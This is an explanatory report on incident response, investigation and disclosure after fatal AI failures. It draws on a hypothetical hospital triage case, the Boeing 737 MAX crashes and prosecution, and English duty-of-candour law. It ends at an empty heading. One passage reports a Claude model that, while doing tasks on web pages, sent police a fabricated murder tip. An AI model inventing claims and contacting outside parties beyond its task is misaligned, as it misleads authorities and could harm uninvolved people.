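# After an AI failure kills many people: how operators should respond, investigate and disclose

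## What an operator owes after a fatal failure, and to whom

Hospitals, carmakers, armies and public agencies now use AI systems in work where a wrong output can kill. When such a failure contributes to deaths, someone has to stop the harm, keep the evidence, find out what went wrong and tell the people who need to know. The names for these tasks are easy to confuse. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, defines *incident response* as containing the harm and recovering from it, *incident reporting* as formally notifying an authority, and *information sharing* as continually exchanging safety findings among developers, researchers and governments. The Forum warns that a legal duty to report does not by itself give anyone the capacity to respond.

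Few events that have killed many people have involved AI. Some of the evidence on how to handle one therefore comes from aviation and medicine, which have dealt with fatal failures for decades, and some comes from AI incidents that killed nobody but still raised the question of whom to tell and when. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) similarly draws lessons from nine US industries, including nuclear power, rail, aviation and healthcare. Such lessons apply only partly to AI, because an air crash happens at one place and time and leaves a wreck, while harm from a single model can spread over many people and separate installations. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists even counting such harm as an unsolved problem.

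### A hypothetical: 60 deaths in 40 hospitals

In a hypothetical case, forty hospitals in the United States and the European Union use the same triage assistant, software that helps staff decide which arriving patients need a doctor first. The assistant runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. After an update, the assistant begins to rate sepsis as less urgent than it is. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and a few hours' delay in treatment can be fatal. In the three weeks before anyone notices the problem, 60 more patients die than would otherwise have died.

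Sixty deaths across 40 hospitals is an average of one and a half per hospital. Emergency departments ordinarily lose patients to sepsis, so one or two more may not look unusual at any one hospital, and the pattern appears when someone adds the hospitals together. Even then, nobody can tell from the total which patients died because of the failure. A chart review can find the patients whom the assistant ranked too low, but some of them would have died under the old version too, and investigators may never be able to give a family more than a probability that the failure caused the death.

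The case leaves open which company built the assistant, and whether the update changed the model itself or the software around it.

### Developer, deployer, operator

The *developer* is the organisation that built the model or system. The *deployer* uses the system in its own work, as each of the 40 hospitals does. *Operator* here means whichever organisation runs the system or is accountable when it fails, which may be the developer, the deployer or both.

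The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has its own terms, which are defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A developer is a "provider", and so is a company that has someone else develop a system and then markets it under its own name. A "downstream provider" integrates a model, whether its own or another company's, into an AI system. The Act also uses "operator", but in a much wider sense that includes importers, distributors and product manufacturers.

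The roles matter because no single party has all the facts. A developer can compare the versions before and after an update but may not know who died. A hospital has that information but may be unaware of the update. Patients and relatives sometimes know things that neither does. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency room in which healthcare staff most often revealed new incidents, while reports from patients, families and the hospital's risk managers helped identify others.

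### Four audiences

Regulators need to hear early, because they can order a product off the market or warn other users while people are still in danger. Early reports will contain little detail. The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume a finished analysis of causes, arguing that they produce premature and unreliable reports. The Forum represents companies that would have to do the reporting, but its objection is a fair reason to design the first report better, though not to drop the early deadline. Sidhu and colleagues describe a European Commission template that starts with what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report.

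Affected people, meaning survivors, bereaved families and others harmed by the failure, need a different kind of account. They want to know what happened to one particular person, whether an AI system had a part in it, what remains uncertain and who will answer their next question. In the hospital case, they may not know that there is anything to ask, because the nurse, rather than the patient, uses the triage assistant. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's reporting framework focuses narrowly on users when identifying who was harmed, while the framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covers a wider range of people. The Frontier Model Forum's brief lists "affected parties" among the actors in incident response but describes no channel for telling them anything. By contrast, EASA's *Understanding aircraft accident investigations*, a public guide from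 the EU's aviation safety agency, treats care for passengers, crew and their families as part of what follows an accident, and notes that some organisations hold meetings to tell them how the investigation is going.

The operator also owes a warning to other operators, who may be running the same model with the same fault that same day. They need the version number, the conditions that triggered the failure, a way to check their own records for it and a way to switch the model off or work around the fault, but not the names of the dead. Developers already have some arrangements for sharing such information. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, which recipients may use only for safety and security. The Forum piloted the scheme with Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta,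 Microsoft and OpenAI. An operator such as a hospital is not part of it, so someone would have to pass the warning on.

The public needs less detail than any of these, but the information must be accurate because people use it to decide whether to keep relying on a system and, as voters, to judge whether officials are doing their job. If the operator stays silent, a fatal failure will still be in the news, but others will supply the facts.

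### Three dates

Accounts of a failure often conflate when it happened, when the operator detected it and when the operator told others. These dates can be far apart, as they were in a Philadelphia incident in which nobody was hurt. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 a Claude model performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages sent the city's police a fabricated tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic, the model's developer, discovered this on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. The tip had gone to spam and never reached a detective.

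The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, which treats two delays as one. Anthropic learned of the incident after 72 days, and the police heard nine days later. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, but the second depended on what people in the company did once they knew.

The distinction matters legally because a reporting deadline often runs from discovery. Under such a rule, an operator that finds a failure and doesn't report it in time is in breach, while one that never looks may not be, unless it has a separate duty to monitor. Automated monitoring alone will not find every failure. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, and they add that operators may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects at all. Operators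 would learn of those harms only if someone outside complained.

Each of these dates is ambiguous. A hospital might date detection from when a nurse first complained, when an engineer compared two versions or when managers accepted the result. The European Commission's template also includes an "end date", which, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. There is also a separate date for when the operator told each audience. A sensible record includes all these dates and marks which are known and which are estimates.

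### Learning and liability

A *safety investigation* is meant to prevent future accidents, while a court or prosecutor decides who was at fault and who must pay. International law keeps the two separate in aviation. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the accident-investigation standards of the United Nations' civil aviation agency, makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and requires it to be separate from any proceedings over blame or liability. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), on air accidents, follows the same principle.

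A pilot or mechanic who expects their statement to appear in an indictment will say less, and the next investigator will learn less. ICAO therefore has states withhold witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and the investigators' own opinions from uses other than the investigation. A designated authority may still release the material if it finds that the benefit outweighs the damage to the current investigation and future ones.

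An operator writing up its own failure has no such protection by default. The details that make its *post-mortem* (the written analysis of what failed, why, and what will change) useful also make it damaging to the operator. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, lists what a candid report may contain: what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. A plaintiff or prosecutor would ask for much the same information.

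Wei and Heim conclude that reporting systems seldom serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals require opposite designs. A voluntary channel to a regulator fails if its intended users expect to be fined. They suggest that AI may need several systems, each with one goal. Their evidence comes from earlier literature and from how US industries organise their reporting. It is better for showing that designers separate the two goals than for measuring how much fear of liability reduces candour.

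The aviation model assumes that courts can assign blame, so investigators don't have to. If an operator shields its analysis and no outside body has the power to establish the facts, the families won't learn what went wrong or get a remedy, and they may only be able to see the documents by suing.

### Finding the cause and keeping the evidence

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused an incident but did not. If a nurse distrusts the assistant's low rating and sends a feverish, confused patient straight to a doctor, the software has failed in the same way as in the fatal cases. Collecting such overrides across 40 hospitals could reveal the problem before deaths do, yet Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for gathering near misses in AI. The term "serious incident" can cause confusion because in aviation it means a near miss, an event with a high probability of an accident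 that differs from an accident "only in the result". The EU AI Act uses the same term for an event that has already led, directly or indirectly, to death or other listed harm.

*Root-cause analysis* works backwards from the harm. In the hospital case, investigators would start with the model under-rating sepsis, then ask why the update changed the ratings, why testing missed it, and why three weeks of use raised no alarm. Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework for tracing failures of AI agents, systems that act with some independence, to the system itself (its training data, for instance), to its context (the tools it could reach) and to errors such as misreading a request. The term "root cause" can mislead because it implies a single cause. ICAO's definitions also include "contributing factors", whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, and most of the useful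 repairs address these factors.

Anyone who reviews a failure afterwards is subject to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once you know it. A reviewer who knows that a patient died of sepsis sees signs of it throughout the chart, but the nurse on duty had a crowded room and a screen showing a low score. A *blame-free post-mortem* tries to correct for this bias. The reviewers assume that staff acted sensibly given what they could see, ask why they didn't catch the error, and promise not to punish people for honest accounts. The promise covers individuals' honest mistakes, but it doesn't excuse concealment or settle what the organisation owes.

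Involving lawyers can add a further protection, *legal privilege*, which is the right to withhold certain communications from courts and opponents. It chiefly covers communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and in many countries also documents that a party prepares for a lawsuit. The underlying facts remain open to discovery, so the date of an update does not become secret because an engineer told a lawyer about it. An operator that runs its investigation through lawyers can let its engineers write frankly, but families and other operators may never read the result. How the legal and engineering departments work together therefore affects what outsiders learn. McGregor, who developed the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, advises corporations in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) to start by integrating their legal and engineering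 efforts.

Privilege does not allow an operator to delete evidence. In US courts, for example, the *duty to preserve evidence* generally begins once a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit or an official inquiry, and it includes suspending the routine deletion of records. For an AI system, the evidence includes much more than the final output. Sidhu and colleagues divide it into technical context, such as users' interactions, the system's actions and changes to its permissions, and organisational context, such as design changes after release, risk assessments and how a decision was approved. Much of this data is private, such as medical data in a hospital, and removing names does not reliably prevent re-identification.

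Preservation can also conflict with the first task. Restoring the previous version of the triage assistant protects the next patient, but it may overwrite the version that failed. If someone has planned for it, engineers can usually do both by copying the faulty version, its settings and its logs as they take it out of service. If the hospital reaches the model over the internet, only the company that hosts the model can make that copy.

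## Boeing 737 MAX: two crashes and what the families were told

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, then the newest version of a widely used short-haul jet. An automated flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed each plane's nose down in response to a false sensor reading.

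Engineers wrote MCAS's rules by hand; it was not a learned model. But Boeing, the developer, had expanded what the software could do without telling everyone who needed to know, and the airlines that deployed it found out only after a crash. Boeing and its regulator then had to decide how much to tell pilots and the public while the aircraft kept flying.

### How MCAS acted on one faulty sensor

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they made its nose pitch up in one extreme manoeuvre, a tight turn at high speed. Airline pilots do not fly that manoeuvre in normal service, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have refused to certify an aircraft that handled badly in it. Boeing therefore added MCAS, which tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. This account comes from the statement of facts in the U.S. Department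 of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) with Boeing, and the company accepts that statement as true.

At first MCAS could activate only in such turns, at roughly 60 to 80% of the speed of sound. Boeing later lowered the minimum to 20%, which covered nearly all of an ordinary flight, including the minutes after take-off. Boeing also dropped the original requirement for a high acceleration reading, so a single faulty part could now trigger the system.

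The part was a small vane on the nose that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. When that vane showed a high angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabiliser by as much as 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. A pilot could stop and reverse the movement with a thumb switch. If the vane still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. If the pilot reversed only part of each movement, the stabiliser ended up further out of position after every cycle, until pulling on the control column could no longer raise the nose. The crew could disconnect the stabiliser's motor with two cut-out switches, but only if they realised in time that they needed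 to.

On the Lion Air flight, the left vane, a used part that a repair shop had miscalibrated, read about 21 degrees too high. The false reading also made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree and set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft dived. The Ethiopian crew did use the cut-out switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back with the hand wheel. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down a final time.

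### What Boeing kept from the training evaluators and pilots

Two groups in the FAA had to approve the MAX. One judged whether the aircraft was airworthy. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need and what the manuals had to cover. Boeing wanted "Level B" training, which a pilot can finish in a few hours on a tablet. "Level D" training generally meant sessions in a full flight simulator, which would have cost airlines far more and made the MAX harder to sell. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX led the team that dealt with the evaluators. In late 2014 he wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, people would say he had cost the company "tens of millions of dollars".

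In June 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot and his colleagues told the FAA's evaluators that MCAS worked only in high-speed turns. When Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, it told the airworthiness side of the FAA but not the evaluators, who provisionally approved Level B training in August 2016 based on the old description. The chief technical pilot discovered the change on 15 November 2016, when MCAS activated at low speed during a simulator session. "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)," he wrote to a colleague in an internal chat. The colleague replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told them.

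Boeing could blame poor internal communication until that day, but it admits that both men then knew the evaluators were misinformed and that it was their job to correct them. They concealed the change and told the evaluators to delete MCAS from their report. The final report, published in July 2017, left MCAS out and required only Level B training. Boeing's manuals and pilot training did not mention MCAS either, so most pilots did not know it existed before the first crash, according to Michigan Public (2021).

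The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two vanes disagreed, but in 2017 Boeing's engineers found that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing judged that this did not affect safety, scheduled the repair for a later software update, and did not tell the airlines or the FAA until after the Lion Air crash.

### From the first crash to the second

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing warned airlines in a bulletin that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the stabiliser push the nose down in repeated bursts. It told pilots to respond with an existing emergency procedure that ended with using the cut-out switches. The next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive requiring airlines to add the instruction to their flight manuals within three days. Neither document named MCAS, which Boeing first described to airlines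 by name on 10 November. Some American pilots complained in confidential safety reports that their manuals had been inadequate.

In late November Boeing was still assuring passengers that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". In an internal risk assessment completed on 3 December, the FAA estimated that without a change to MCAS the MAX would have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, assuming the fleet grew to some 4,800 aircraft and flew for decades. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and relied on the directive to protect passengers in the meantime. A committee of the US House of Representatives made the estimate public in December 2019, nine months after the second crash.

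After the Ethiopian crash, China grounded the MAX first, and the European Union followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019 and allowed it back into service on 18 November 2020, as Courthouse News reports. Boeing's redesign made MCAS less powerful and had it use both vanes, according to Fortune (2024).

### Was it defensible to keep flying?

The decision is hard to excuse in hindsight, but it has to be judged on the information the FAA had in December 2018. There was a case for letting the aircraft keep flying. The faulty vane had a maintenance history, and the emergency procedure was not new. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft, used the cut-out switches and landed safely. Boeing was also already working on a permanent fix.

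The FAA's estimate is also less alarming over a few months than over the life of the fleet. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. About 350 MAXs were flying that winter, so the period between the two crashes added fewer than 130 aircraft-years. By the FAA's figures, the chance of another such crash in that time was a little over 1%. But under normal design rules, a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. At a typical 3,500 hours a year per aircraft, the FAA's estimate was about 30 times that rate. Regulators sometimes accept a higher risk for a short period while a manufacturer prepares a repair, and one could argue from these numbers for doing so with a firm end date.

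The assessment, however, assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to the fault, and the evidence for that was poor. Of the two crews that had met the fault, one had died and the other had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The fleet had already lost an aircraft in fewer than 200 aircraft-years of flying, about fifty times the rate the FAA was now predicting. A single crash is weak evidence of a rate, but it was reason enough to check the assumption before relying on it, for example by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator with all the alarms going off at once. Ryan (2026) notes in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and is independent of the FAA, later recommended changes to how certification treats pilots' responses to multiple alerts.

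So the FAA could defend waiting for the new software, but not relying on a short manual entry in the meantime. It could have required simulator training for every MAX pilot. It could also have given airlines and pilots the estimate and the assumption behind it, so they could decide for themselves whether to fly.

### Who investigates a crash, and how

Under ICAO's Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, though it may delegate all or part of it to another country. The countries that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft may each send an accredited representative, who can examine the wreckage, interview witnesses and see the evidence. Indonesia and Ethiopia therefore led the two inquiries, and the NTSB represented the United States in both, with Boeing and the FAA as its advisers. This arrangement gives investigators access to the people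 who understand the design without giving the manufacturer control over the report.

A country whose citizens died has a smaller role. It may appoint an expert to visit the scene, follow the progress of the investigation and receive the final report. Many countries were in this position after the Ethiopian crash, because the passengers came from more than 30 countries. Families have no formal role in the investigation.

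The lead country sends out a preliminary report within 30 days. It contains established facts and does not have to identify a cause, which largely answers the complaint that early deadlines force premature conclusions. Indonesia published its preliminary report 30 days after its crash, and Ethiopia 25 days after its own. The final report should follow within 12 months if possible. If it doesn't, the lead country should issue an interim statement on each anniversary. The other participating countries have 60 days to comment on the draft, and the lead country must either amend it or, if they ask, attach their comments. The report must not apportion blame or liability, and US law separately bars the use of NTSB reports in damages suits.

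Indonesia finished its investigation in just under a year. Its report listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the miscalibrated vane, gaps in the airline's maintenance records and how the crew worked together. Ethiopia took three years and nine months, and American and French investigators publicly disputed its final report, released in December 2022. All sides agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down because of a false reading. Ethiopia attributed the false reading to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production, while the NTSB said the evidence pointed to a bird striking the vane. The NTSB also said the report neglected the crew's actions, such as leaving the engines at take-off power, and the airline's failure to prepare its pilots. Ethiopia did not attach the American comments to its report, although Annex 13 requires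 this, so the NTSB published them itself. France's investigation bureau, which had read out the flight recorders, also published criticism of how the report treated the crew.

Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and the United States is home to Boeing and the FAA, so both countries had a stake in the findings. France had less at stake, so its support for the point about the crew deserves some weight. None of this excuses the design, since the crew had to cope with a fault that Boeing's software created. A family reading both documents would find two different accounts of why the vane failed, and there is no higher body to decide between them. Something similar could happen in the hypothetical hospital case, where patients died in several countries and no country would have an obvious claim to lead the investigation.

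### What US law provides for the families of air-crash victims

The US Congress passed the Aviation Disaster Family Assistance Act in 1996 after families complained of chaotic and callous treatment following several crashes. The Act requires the NTSB to appoint a staff member as the families' point of contact and name an independent charity, in practice the American Red Cross, to coordinate emotional support. As far as practicable, the NTSB must also brief families before it briefs the press and tell them about public hearings, which they may attend.

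Airlines must file plans in advance that promise a free telephone line, enough trained staff to run it, and notice to each family before any public release of passengers' names. They must also consult families about remains and belongings, including any that investigators have held. Lawyers may not make unsolicited contact with families about a lawsuit in the first 45 days after a crash. A 1997 law requires foreign airlines that fly to the United States to file similar plans.

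These duties apply to accidents on US soil, so they did not cover either MAX crash. They also fall on the airline and the NTSB, not the manufacturer, although Boeing knew far more than Lion Air or Ethiopian Airlines about why the nose kept dropping. The Act ensures that families hear official news first, but it creates no general duty of candour, so it does not require the company at fault to tell them what it knows.

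### The criminal case

Much of what the families eventually learned about Boeing's conduct came from prosecutors. But when a representative of the Ethiopian Airlines families contacted the Justice Department in February 2020, the department said that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, although prosecutors were well into a two-year inquiry. The department later apologised for not conferring with the families and blamed an "internal miscommunication", according to the Fifth Circuit's ruling in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026).

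In January 2021 the U.S. Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA's training evaluators. The department said the conspiracy ran from November 2016 to December 2018, continuing after the first crash. On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept its promises.

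The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) gave the reasons for deferring prosecution. Boeing had not come forward voluntarily, and its response had "frustrated" the investigation for the first six months, but it had then cooperated, reorganised its engineering and safety departments and replaced senior leaders. Prosecutors saw no need for an independent monitor because they believed the misconduct was not widespread and senior managers had not facilitated it. They also took into account that other employees had told the FAA's airworthiness officials about the change to MCAS. In September 2020, the House committee had spread the blame more widely, faulting Boeing's engineers, its management and the FAA's oversight.

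Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion, of which 70% was compensation for airlines, less whatever it had already paid them. The $243.6 million fine was the minimum under federal sentencing guidelines and only equalled what Boeing estimated it had saved by avoiding simulator training.

| | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | a further $243.6 million |
| Families | $500 million | a further $444.5 million |
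| Airlines | $1,770 million | none |
| Compliance, quality and safety spending | no fixed sum | at least $455 million |
| Total | $2,513.6 million | about $1,143 million |

The families learned of the agreement after the department had made it, and in December 2021 they asked the court to set it aside. They relied on the Crime Victims' Rights Act, which gives victims of federal crimes the right to confer with prosecutors, to be treated fairly and to be told in good time about any deferred prosecution agreement. The department had believed that people killed in the crashes were not victims of a fraud on the FAA. In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that they were, because the conspiracy had "directly and proximately harmed" them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. As the families' lawyer Paul Cassell explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's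 *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the judge reasoned that if Boeing had told the truth, the FAA would have required training that would have prevented both crashes.

In February 2023 O'Connor found that the department had broken the law by not conferring with the families, through legal error rather than bad faith, but that he had no power to change the agreement. In December 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, called the families' challenge premature and said that the trial court would have to uphold their rights at every later stage.

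Three weeks later a panel blew out of another 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme against fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024 as contrary to the public interest. Prosecutors held a video call with the families about dropping the charge on 16 May 2025 and signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing on 29 May.

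The agreement doubled the total fine to $487.2 million, the legal maximum, with credit for what Boeing had already paid. The safety spending counts from July 2024, so it includes money Boeing spent before signing. Boeing's directors must meet any families who wish to attend, with at least 80% of the board there in person, and Boeing may not publicly contradict the facts it has admitted. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing will have a compliance consultant of its own choosing instead of a monitor.

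The Justice Department said that Boeing had made "significant changes" and that a trial might end in an acquittal and no further punishment, according to Fortune's September 2025 report. The risk was real, since a Texas jury had acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot of defrauding the company's airline customers in March 2022. But the case against Boeing was stronger than the case against him, because the company had promised in 2021 not to dispute the admitted facts if the prosecution resumed. Air Freight News quoted Boeing's argument that only the government can decide whether to prosecute and that an agreement not to do so "does not require court approval". Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families had supported the deal and dozens more had not opposed it, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to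 revive a criminal case against Boeing*.

The families who objected wanted a public trial or a special prosecutor. They also said that prosecutors had misled them on the video call by promising to support their right to be heard by the judge, then signing a deal that bound the government whatever the judge decided. The deal did bar the department from prosecuting even if the court refused to dismiss the charge. O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He wrote that the deal did not make Boeing accountable enough to keep air passengers safe (Fortune, 2025), but held that disagreeing with the government did not entitle him to block it.

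The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' appeal on 31 March 2026. It held that the video call had satisfied the duty to confer, that prosecutors had never said they would wait for the judge before signing, and that the Act gave it no power to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. It also held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had already ended that agreement. The Volokh Conspiracy calls this a bait-and-switch, since the same court had told the families in 2023 that their challenge was too early. The mootness reasoning is coherent as contract law, but it means that Boeing's breach also ended the families' complaint about how prosecutors had made the agreement, and that a violation a judge had found in 2023 never led to a remedy. The families asked the full court to close what they called a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max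 Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). In May the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

Ryan reports that payments from the $444.5 million fund were about to begin in September 2026, fifteen months after Boeing signed. Each victim's estate receives an equal share of nearly $1.3 million, and families who take the money can still sue. Some have gone to trial. The family of a former United Nations executive who died on the Ethiopian flight was preparing for a federal jury trial in Illinois, the third over that crash, according to Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*. Boeing accepted liability for the crash in 2021, so the jury must decide how much the company will pay.

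## Telling patients and bereaved families the truth: the duty of candour in Britain and disclosure programmes in US hospitals

A *duty of candour* is a legal duty to tell affected people or inquiries the truth without waiting for them to ask. Hospitals in England have had one since 2014, and must tell patients or relatives when care goes seriously wrong, whether the mistake came from a surgeon, a nurse or a piece of software. No law required Boeing to explain the 737 MAX crashes to the victims' families.

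Fieldfisher, a law firm that represents patients, traces the duty to a campaign that began after a boy named Robbie Powell died in 1990, and to the cover-up of poor care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, which a public inquiry reported on in 2013. The duty first applied to National Health Service (NHS) trusts, and in 2015 ministers extended it to other providers, such as private hospitals and care homes.

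### What an English hospital must say

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates health and care in England. Its guidance for providers, *The duty of candour* (2022), separates a general duty to be open with patients from a specific procedure for "notifiable safety incidents". *Duty of Candour June 24 guidance* (2024), from the care providers' association HCPA, lists three tests for such an incident, none of which requires anyone to be at fault: it was unintended or unexpected, it happened during care that the CQC regulates, and a healthcare professional could reasonably think that it has caused, or might cause, death or at least moderate harm.

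An NHS hospital's duty of candour covers a death that appears, to a reasonable professional, to result directly from the incident rather than from the patient's illness. In the hypothetical triage failure, a hospital that finds a wrongly low score and a long wait in a dead patient's chart should therefore tell the family without waiting for proof that the failure caused the death.

Under CQC's *Regulations for service providers and managers*, the hospital must do this "as soon as reasonably practicable" after it becomes aware of the incident. There is no fixed deadline. Someone representing the hospital speaks in person to the patient or, after a death, to whoever lawfully acts for the patient. Under *The Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014*, that person must give a true account of all the facts the hospital knows on that date, say what further enquiries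 it thinks appropriate, and apologise. The hospital must then repeat all this in writing, send the results of its enquiries later, and offer reasonable support throughout. If the family does not want to talk, the hospital keeps a record of its attempts to reach them.

Because the account covers only what the hospital knows that day, an unfinished investigation is no excuse for silence.

The regulations define an apology as an expression of sorrow or regret. Under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence. But if the hospital also tells the family that staff ignored a warning about the software, the family can use that fact in court.

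Failing to notify the family properly is a criminal offence, with a maximum fine of £2,500. The CQC can also restrict or cancel a provider's registration. It brought its first prosecution for this offence in 2020, against University Hospitals Plymouth NHS Trust, which had failed to be open or to apologise promptly after a 91-year-old woman died following an endoscopy. The court fined the trust £1,600 and ordered it to pay about £10,800 in costs. Sums this small will not deter a large hospital, so compliance depends mostly on managers' willingness and the regulator's power over registration. A software supplier has no duty under these regulations, even if only it knows what changed in an update.

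Official reviews have been critical. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the NHS, examined 22 cases of avoidable death in *Broken Trust* (2023), found that hospitals had often made the harm worse by responding defensively to families, and called for an independent review of the duty. In 2024 the Infected Blood Inquiry, which investigated how NHS treatment gave thousands of people HIV and hepatitis, recommended extending the duty to individual leaders. When the Department of Health and Social Care consulted patients, staff and organisations the same year, fewer than half of those who replied thought people understood the duty's purpose well, and some said hospitals treated it as a box to tick. The Ombudsman's report and the consultation both show that a hospital can send the required letter without giving the family an honest explanation. They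 don't show how often hospitals comply, because the Ombudsman chose cases that had gone badly and the department heard only from people who chose to reply.

### The Hillsborough Law

The hospital duty does not apply to the police, ministers or most other officials. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, better known as the Hillsborough Law, would place a duty of candour on them when they deal with inquiries and inquests. Hillsborough is the football stadium in Sheffield where a crush on 15 April 1989 killed 97 Liverpool supporters. The police commander said that fans had forced open a gate that he had ordered his officers to open. In 2012 an independent panel found that the police had altered 164 statements, 116 of them to remove or change criticism of the police.

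In 2021 a judge stopped the trial of two retired officers and a former police solicitor over the altered statements. The police had prepared the statements for a public inquiry with no statutory powers, and the judge ruled that misleading such an inquiry did not pervert the course of public justice. The Bill therefore covers non-statutory inquiries set up by a minister, as well as statutory inquiries and coroners' investigations.

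The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe a duty with two stages. An authority or official with relevant information must first tell the inquiry that they have it, without waiting to be asked. Once the inquiry gives a written direction, they must provide the information, point out what is especially significant and correct any errors. An authority must also state its position. Both must act promptly and "without favour" to their own position. The chief executive or equivalent is personally responsible for taking reasonable steps to make the organisation comply. Legal privilege still applies.

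Anyone who breaches the duty in order to obstruct an inquiry, or recklessly fails to give an inquiry the help it has directed, could go to prison for up to two years. A separate offence of misleading the public, also with a two-year maximum, would cover serious dishonesty by officials that causes or could cause harm. The ministry's example is a hospital chief executive who tells staff to lie to the press about a major incident. The offence would not cover a doctor's conversation with one patient. The Bill would also give bereaved families free legal representation, whatever their income, at any inquest where a public authority is an interested party.

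The duty covers private companies in some circumstances. A company must help an inquiry if it had health and safety responsibilities connected with the incident, or if it had a direct contract with a public authority and its service significantly affected the public. The ministry gives the example of a software supplier in a case like the Post Office Horizon scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people who ran local post offices.

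If some of the 40 hospitals in the triage case were NHS hospitals, the company that sold them the assistant would probably owe an inquiry this help. A developer that only licensed the underlying model to that company might not, because it would have no direct contract with the hospitals. Prosecutors could charge a company for something it did abroad only if it was incorporated in the UK. The offence of misleading the public applies only to public authorities and officials, so an ordinary supplier could mislead the press without committing it.

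The duty is also owed to the inquiry, not to the families, who would still need the hospital rules or an inquest to get answers. Public Law Project's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026), a briefing from a legal charity, supported the Bill but argued that it should also cover ombudsman investigations. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*, the government now plans to extend the duty to key ombudsman investigations and to investigations of serious healthcare incidents. That extension would matter for AI failures in hospitals because most hospital deaths never lead to a public inquiry.

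### The dispute over the intelligence services

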